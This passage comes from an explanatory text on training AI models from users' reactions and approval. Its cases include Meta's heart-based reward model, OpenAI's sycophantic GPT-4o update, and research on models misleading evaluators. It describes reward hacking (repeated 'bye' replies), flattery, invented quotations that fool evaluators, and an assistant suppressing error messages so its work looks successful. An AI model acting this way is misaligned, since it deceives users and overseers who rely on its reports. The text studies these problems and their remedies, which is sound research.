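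The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with continued use. When the share of a new user's messages that received hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher. These correlations don't show that hearts lead people to return, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back more.

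The researchers used these reactions to build a reward model that predicts the probability that a reply gets a heart. They trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, chosen so that 10 percent of the replies had hearts. At the rate users normally leave hearts, it would take about 100 million messages to collect those 100,000 hearts. The paper doesn't report how much time users spent leaving hearts, but each one took only a moment, and the users had come to chat.

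Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, whereas TAMER ignores silence. The reward model can still learn which replies are more likely to attract hearts. When the researchers tested it on later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85 percent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score for each version closely tracked the change in hearts that the version had received from users (a correlation of 0.95). But it was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

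A separate test suggests that the single-reply format reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was 3 percent less accurate at ranking replies than one trained on the full comparisons.

### What the extra hearts cost

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot. They used the model of hearts, a helpfulness model trained on comparisons by expert annotators, and a safety model trained on experts' labels. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and learned to write more like the one the relevant reward model scored highest. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original chatbot. Only the weight on hearts changed between versions, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

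Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

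The aggressive version received 28 percent more hearts than the baseline, and the moderate version 9.7 percent more. The researchers calculated that the moderate version's true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because they treated every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The aggressive version's gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

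Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons, which don't set a zero point for its scores. The difference between two scores is more informative. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these scores, a gap of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56 percent of the time.

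The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also learned to say "bye" more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often left one at the end of a chat. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn when a user typed something unclear. This is reward hacking, since a farewell predicts a heart but doesn't make a conversation good. The researchers saw no reward hacking in the moderate version, but its rate of "bye" nearly tripled. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One remedy the researchers suggest is to reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score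 is high.

Because only one weight changed and users were assigned at random, the experiment is strong evidence that people's reactions can change how a chatbot behaves. But each user had very little influence on the result, because one reward model learned from everyone's hearts and everyone with the same version got the same chatbot. Cobot, by contrast, kept a separate policy for each user.

### The flattering update

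OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

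To train a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI starts with a pretrained model, trains it on ideal replies written by people or other models, and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

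Adding a new signal can change a model's behaviour even if the weights of the old ones stay the same. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.) If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings signal a weight of w, the honest reply totals 0.8 + 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third.

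OpenAI believes that something like this happened, but it does not blame only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

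The account includes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Meta's experiment makes it plausible that the ratings mattered, but hearts and thumbs are different signals, and the two companies combined them with different rewards.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of trial users. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the trial users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

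The user trial was a weak check because it partly measured what the update had been trained to increase. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down, users' choices between replies, and patterns of use. If flattery gets more thumbs-up in training, it will probably get more in the trial too, so a model made worse by flattery will look better. Meta's test had a similar weakness as a measure of quality because it counted hearts, but the researchers also tracked helpfulness and safety and read sample replies.

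According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, OpenAI called the winning candidate "HH", and users of HH came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it because they prioritised engagement. OpenAI's own account mentions positive signals from users but doesn't say that the aim was to bring them back.

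The investigation also suggests that the problem began before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Because those conversations took place before the update, removing it could not have removed their cause.

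OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy before release and give more weight to experts' impressions.
- It would consider an early testing phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.
- It would announce updates more openly and describe their known limitations.

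In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A user may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and later regret following it, but the rating stays in the data. OpenAI also acknowledged that one default personality cannot suit everyone, and promised to let users choose among several personalities and influence a conversation as it happens. Users' ratings had trained a shared model, so someone who disliked flattery would get more of it if other users rewarded it.

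### Learning from complaints

Users also write to chatbots about what went wrong, and these messages give much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. In 26.5 percent of messages, by their count, users tried the same request again and included some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25 percent of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

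The researchers used these messages in two ways. In the first, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the reply that had disappointed the user and the user's next message, and asked it to rewrite the reply. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, the model wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scored them using a written summary of the user's preferences. The researchers then trained the Llama model to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one.

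Both versions use direct preference optimisation, which turns comparisons into training without a separate reward model at that stage. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives each reply the reward

R = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

where β is a constant. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the rewrite and halved that of the disappointing reply, the formula predicts that a person would choose the rewrite 80 percent of the time. Training pushes this figure up.

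This method comes closer to learning each user's wishes than Meta's did. All users still share one model, but during training the model also receives a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that person's earlier conversations. After training, it can adapt to a new user from a summary of their past conversations.

To test the models, the researchers held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, compared each tested model's reply with ChatGPT's original one and judged which the user would prefer. The table shows how often o3 chose the tested model's reply when that model had a summary of the user's preferences.

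| How the model was trained | Chosen over ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's comments | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's comments | 54.9% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's preferences | 48.4% |
| Rewards based on the user's preferences | 52.5% |

The comments helped, but rewriting without them accounts for 16 of the 23.6 points gained. In another test, ten people compared replies from the trained models and the original Llama model to requests drawn at random from the collection. They chose the trained models 72.6 and 74 percent of the time. Nobody asked the original users whether the model had understood what they wanted.

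The users' comments also worked only after heavy filtering. Training on all the rewrites produced a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 after filtering. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with data of low overall quality. Some of the feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request, but the researchers also count feedback that conflicts with "common expectations" as noise. The filter could therefore remove what made the request of a user with unusual taste different.

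Variety among users also helped, as conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten. In a sample of these users, 84.5 percent seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and only 4.9 percent a casual, humorous one. A language model inferred these preferences, and the ChatGPT users whose conversations were collected may differ from Meta's users. Still, the figures suggest that hearts could mislead a company about which tone users prefer, because people leave them mostly in emotional conversations and seldom after getting help with a report.

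In a last experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution seemed wrong but did not correct it. After training on 10,000 such cases, the model averaged 31.8 percent accuracy on four reasoning tests, up from 26.5 percent. The simulated users knew where the mistakes were because human annotators had marked them in advance, whereas an ordinary person asking for help with the same problem might not have noticed them.

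### Code that people had to fix anyway

Programmers often fix an assistant's code suggestions, and the fixed version shows what the assistant should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected these fixes from a tool that suggests code as people type. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used the tool each day, making an average of 273 requests each.

When the coding assistant makes a suggestion, the software records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks what the programmer does between these two points, whether she accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. Once she moves on, it saves the code she has left there. Another language model trims this code to a suitable length, a further check removes faulty or unsafe examples, and the assistant learns to produce the trimmed code directly. This is closer to demonstration than to evaluative feedback, but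 it takes programmers no extra time.

Using 50,000 of these examples, the developers raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted from 25.7 to 35.7 percent over five months. Among users outside the company, acceptance was 25 percent for the old model and 37.6 percent for the new one. The developers also adjusted how often and at what length the assistant made suggestions. The share of all code that came from the assistant rose from 36.1 to 40.6 percent among outside users, so the higher acceptance rate did not come simply from limiting it to easy suggestions. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, and the developers kept improving their data processing during the five months, so the internal gain reflects their work as well as the programmers' repairs.

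The assistant learned what programmers generally write, with no separate model for each person. The developers gave unusual edits less weight so that it would not pick up individual quirks. They also warn that the code a person leaves in place may be a quick compromise. The assistant's trainers were skilled at the task, so the result is weak evidence about lay trainers who can judge work but not do it.

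### When thanks are not approval

A company can filter its data and run trials before it releases a model, but an assistant that learns by itself on someone's phone may have no such checks. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this kind of learning with small language models that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The study covers 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In most runs, the model shopped in a simulated online store, and a program played its user.

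The first experiment had five kinds of judge. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the purchases matched the requests on day 14.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's clear approval, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, after reading the user's words | 23.1 |
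| Nothing (no training) | 14.2 |

Models that judged themselves improved for about a week and then got worse. In the year-long runs, their average fell from 52 around day 6 to 5 at the end. Each figure in the table comes from only four or five runs, and the runs trained on clear approval ranged from 14 to 61. The models also learned a narrow skill, mostly completing a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out.

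Kongsilp next built a separate program, which the assistant could not alter, to read users' reactions. The simulated users were more realistic this time, and some were polite about failure. In one case the assistant bought nothing, and the user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The program gave this reaction the highest possible score. After training on such replies, three of the five runs collapsed on the first day. Sophie's trainers had similarly used praise as encouragement.

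A new version of the program first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1 percent of polite failures for success, down from 15.8 percent. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 that models reached when they learned from the true outcome. But clear approval was rare, and these runs received only about two lessons a day. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their lessons were correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why. In an earlier experiment, runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks, so scarcity alone may not explain the decline.

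Each assistant learned from its own simulated user, but the study measured success by a fixed score, so it didn't test whether the assistant could learn a user's personal taste. Kongsilp also designed the shoppers and wrote an example much like the polite failure into the new program's instructions, so the improvement might be smaller with real people.

In the last experiment, another language model played the customers from an existing test of customer-service agents. The agent changed bookings and orders in a database that the customers couldn't see. One customer asked it to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it even though it had not completed the task. The program correctly classified such thanks as satisfaction, but the agent had failed in 80 percent of the conversations the program accepted. After 30 days, the larger of the two models tested completed 4 percent of its test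 tasks, down from 23 percent.

Models that learned from the true outcome, as recorded in the database, also got worse overall, falling from 23 to 13 percent. With three runs of each kind, the difference between their 13 percent and the 4 percent for models that learned from customers' thanks could be chance. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, which both groups had practised. By the end, models that learned from the database completed 35 percent of these tasks, compared with 2 percent for models that learned from customers' thanks.

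## When people approve of work they cannot check

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp objects. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the object, and the people judging it approved. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

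The evaluators knew what a grasp looks like, but they couldn't tell from a flat image whether they were seeing one. Kongsilp's simulated customers had a similar problem because they couldn't see the bookings. People are less likely to recognise good work when they can't see part of it or don't have enough time to check it.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on human approval affects people's judgement. The researchers used two tasks for which they already knew the right answers.

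In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

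These evaluators were more skilled than most lay trainers. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the 10 programmers were students experienced in Python. The researchers dropped another ten candidates for each task after a trial round. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The whole study took 150 hours of human time.

The evaluators measured the results but did not train the models, which had 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from 8,525 human judgements of similar answers, and another with a reward model built from 38,716 general comparisons of chatbot replies. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests instead. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had tested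 each program with only 2.4 simple cases on average. It agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
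| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real performance hardly changed. For the reading model trained on general comparisons, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise isn't due to the model failing different questions. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

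The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. On the programming task they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But after training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set, yet it often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

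Wen and colleagues also tried to catch wrong programs with a detector that measures a model's internal activity. It was hardly better than guessing on their model, although a similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What the model had not read

The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training software cut off the stories after a few hundred tokens. By their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. The model being trained usually had no way to find the right answer, and its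 reward couldn't depend on finding it, so it could improve only by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with general comparisons. With the original set-up, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, compared with a drop from about 52 to 50 in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose.

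In an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also argue that withholding the story was realistic, because busy people can't check a long article for every answer. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended.

The critique narrows the finding but doesn't overturn it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so it still holds that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. They also found shortened texts in roughly a third of the programming problems, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task. The reading experiments are therefore good evidence about what happens when a model can't work out the answer and its judge can't check it. Because a model that could answer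 correctly learned to do so, they are poor evidence that training on human approval usually has this effect. But chatbots do get questions they can't answer, and the critics accept that training on users' reactions has misled people in practice, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### An error that never reaches the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed the same problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, the evaluator sees only some of what happened, so she has to guess the rest. Let s be a complete course of events, G(s) its real value to her, and o what she observes. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after observing o. To her, the behaviour appears to be worth

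Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

which is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. She then chooses between two pieces of behaviour by the Bradley-Terry formula, but with these apparent values in place of the real ones. Standard training assumes that she saw everything, so the agent learns to maximise apparent value.

Suppose an assistant is installing a program with an optional extra that doesn't work on the user's computer. One policy is to check compatibility, leave out the extra and record this in the log, a result worth 1 to the user. A second policy is to try to install the extra, fail, leave the computer in a mess worth −2, and suppress the error message. A successful installation of the extra would be worth 3 and would also leave a log without errors. The user sees only the log. When it is clean, she believes there is an 80 percent chance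 that everything worked and a 20 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure, so the second policy appears to be worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.

| Policy | What the log shows | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the error | extra left out, incompatible | 1 | 1 |
| Hide the error | no errors | −2 | 2 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the evaluator prefers the hidden error 73 percent of the time. If she assigns probability p to success when the log is clean, hiding the error appears to be worth 5p − 2, which is more than 1 whenever p is above 0.6. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than the best one and increases how much the evaluator overestimates it.

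Distrust causes a different problem. On a computer where the extra does work, the assistant can install it quietly, for a real value of 3, or print a long report that proves its success but wastes some of the user's time, for a value of 2.5. The quiet installation again appears to be worth 5p − 2, so the long report looks better unless p is above 0.9. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. With these numbers, no level of trust prevents both problems. Below 0.6 the assistant writes needless reports, above 0.9 it hides errors, and in between it does one or the other, depending on whether the extra works.

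The general theorem applies when no policy both looks best and is best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that feedback is unlimited, and that people choose according to the formula. It doesn't show how often such cases arise or how much harm they do. The agent doesn't have to intend anything, since the assistant in the example only learns which logs earn approval.

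More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, because the evaluator would make the same mistake each time. Lang and colleagues tried giving the learning algorithm a correct description of what the evaluator believes. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while training with the description found it in three, once by luck. But an engineer would have to know each evaluator's beliefs, and even then some questions can't be answered from the data. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, no number of comparisons can show how much the evaluator minds the suppression.

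### More time, a better view, or the outcome itself

The simplest remedy is to give people more time to check. People working without a time limit had determined the correct answers in the reading task, so human readers could answer the questions. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their study doesn't show how much longer evaluators would have needed. Longer checks also add many hours of work, since 10,000 judgements take 500 hours at three minutes each and 2,500 hours at fifteen. Extra time helps only if the evidence is available. One of the reading task's reward models was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit but couldn't read the whole story.

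An evaluator can also wait to see what the work leads to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied advice chatbots, including shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored a purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the purchase did meet the requirement, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $500 when a $400 television was suitable scored 0.8.

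When feedback came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real score fell below zero. One assistant falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two televisions had one. The researchers then simulated what happened after the purchase and collected feedback only once the outcome was known. The assistant trained this way truthfully said that none of the televisions was 8K, and its customers' average real score became positive.

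This method suits lay trainers well, because a buyer who can't judge a salesman's claims can still tell whether the television does what she wanted. However, the training feedback came from another language model playing the customers, with 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice. People took part only in a later study, in which they got better outcomes and were more satisfied with the assistants trained with hindsight. An engineer also has to supply the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant can't gain by distorting the simulated outcomes, because the simulator can't access what the assistant told the customer. But if the simulator is wrong about how purchases turn out, the customer will judge an outcome that wouldn't have happened.

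### Listening to two advisers

AI systems might help a person judge work she can't check. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and she decides which is right. The hope is that each will expose the other's false claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. The participants had no expertise in the topics, which included supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

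People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate corrected some mistakes but left people far from reliable. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to distinguish 57.6 percent from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, though each verdict then takes several people's time.

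People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In the combined debate and group-discussion data, people who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate were right 74 percent of the time, so a developer might train only on confident judgements. That could fail once a model has learned from those judgements. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training led more evaluators to approve wrong arguments with complete confidence. Carro and colleagues didn't train a model on their judges' verdicts, so their study doesn't show whether debaters would learn to exploit the judges.

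Other results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after talking to one AI adviser, especially if they already held mainstream views. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a debate made no difference to people checking facts, possibly because they ignored it. Seeing the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning strongly influenced them. They were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but they also tended to follow it when it was wrong.

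In a debate, the person still gives the verdict, and she doesn't need technical knowledge to do it. Her control is weaker than with TAMER, because she judges two descriptions of the work instead of watching it. If the AI also displays a verdict that she usually copies, she has little control left. Developers can go further and let an AI do the judging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a critic during training made it harder for a model to exploit an AI judge, but this arrangement has no human trainer.

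### Tests, proofs and the return of the coded reward

In some fields a program can check the work instead of a person. Wen and colleagues also trained models on real correctness, using the answer key for the reading task and all the tests for each programming problem. The models became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less than it had before. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the model had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it, so many evaluators marked themselves unsure. A trainer who relied on her own judgement would hardly have noticed the improvement, let alone been able to teach it.

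A formal proof can cover every case, while tests cover only some. It is an argument written in a strict logical language, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. But the checker can't establish that the proved statement is what somebody wanted. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list and states the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies this requirement. She also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

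Using tests and proofs to judge a model's work brings back the coded reward that human feedback was meant to replace. They suit programming and mathematics, where people can state precisely what counts as correct, but not the tone of a letter or the comfort of a drive. Whoever writes the tests also decides what the model learns to aim for. A lay user can still choose the task and reject the finished program, but she can't change that aim unless someone turns her wish into code.

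She could write simple tests herself, such as checking that an invoicing program gives the right total for three orders she has added up by hand. But the programming model in Wen and colleagues' main experiment was trained on a reward based on tests like these, and the training hardly made its programs more likely to be correct.
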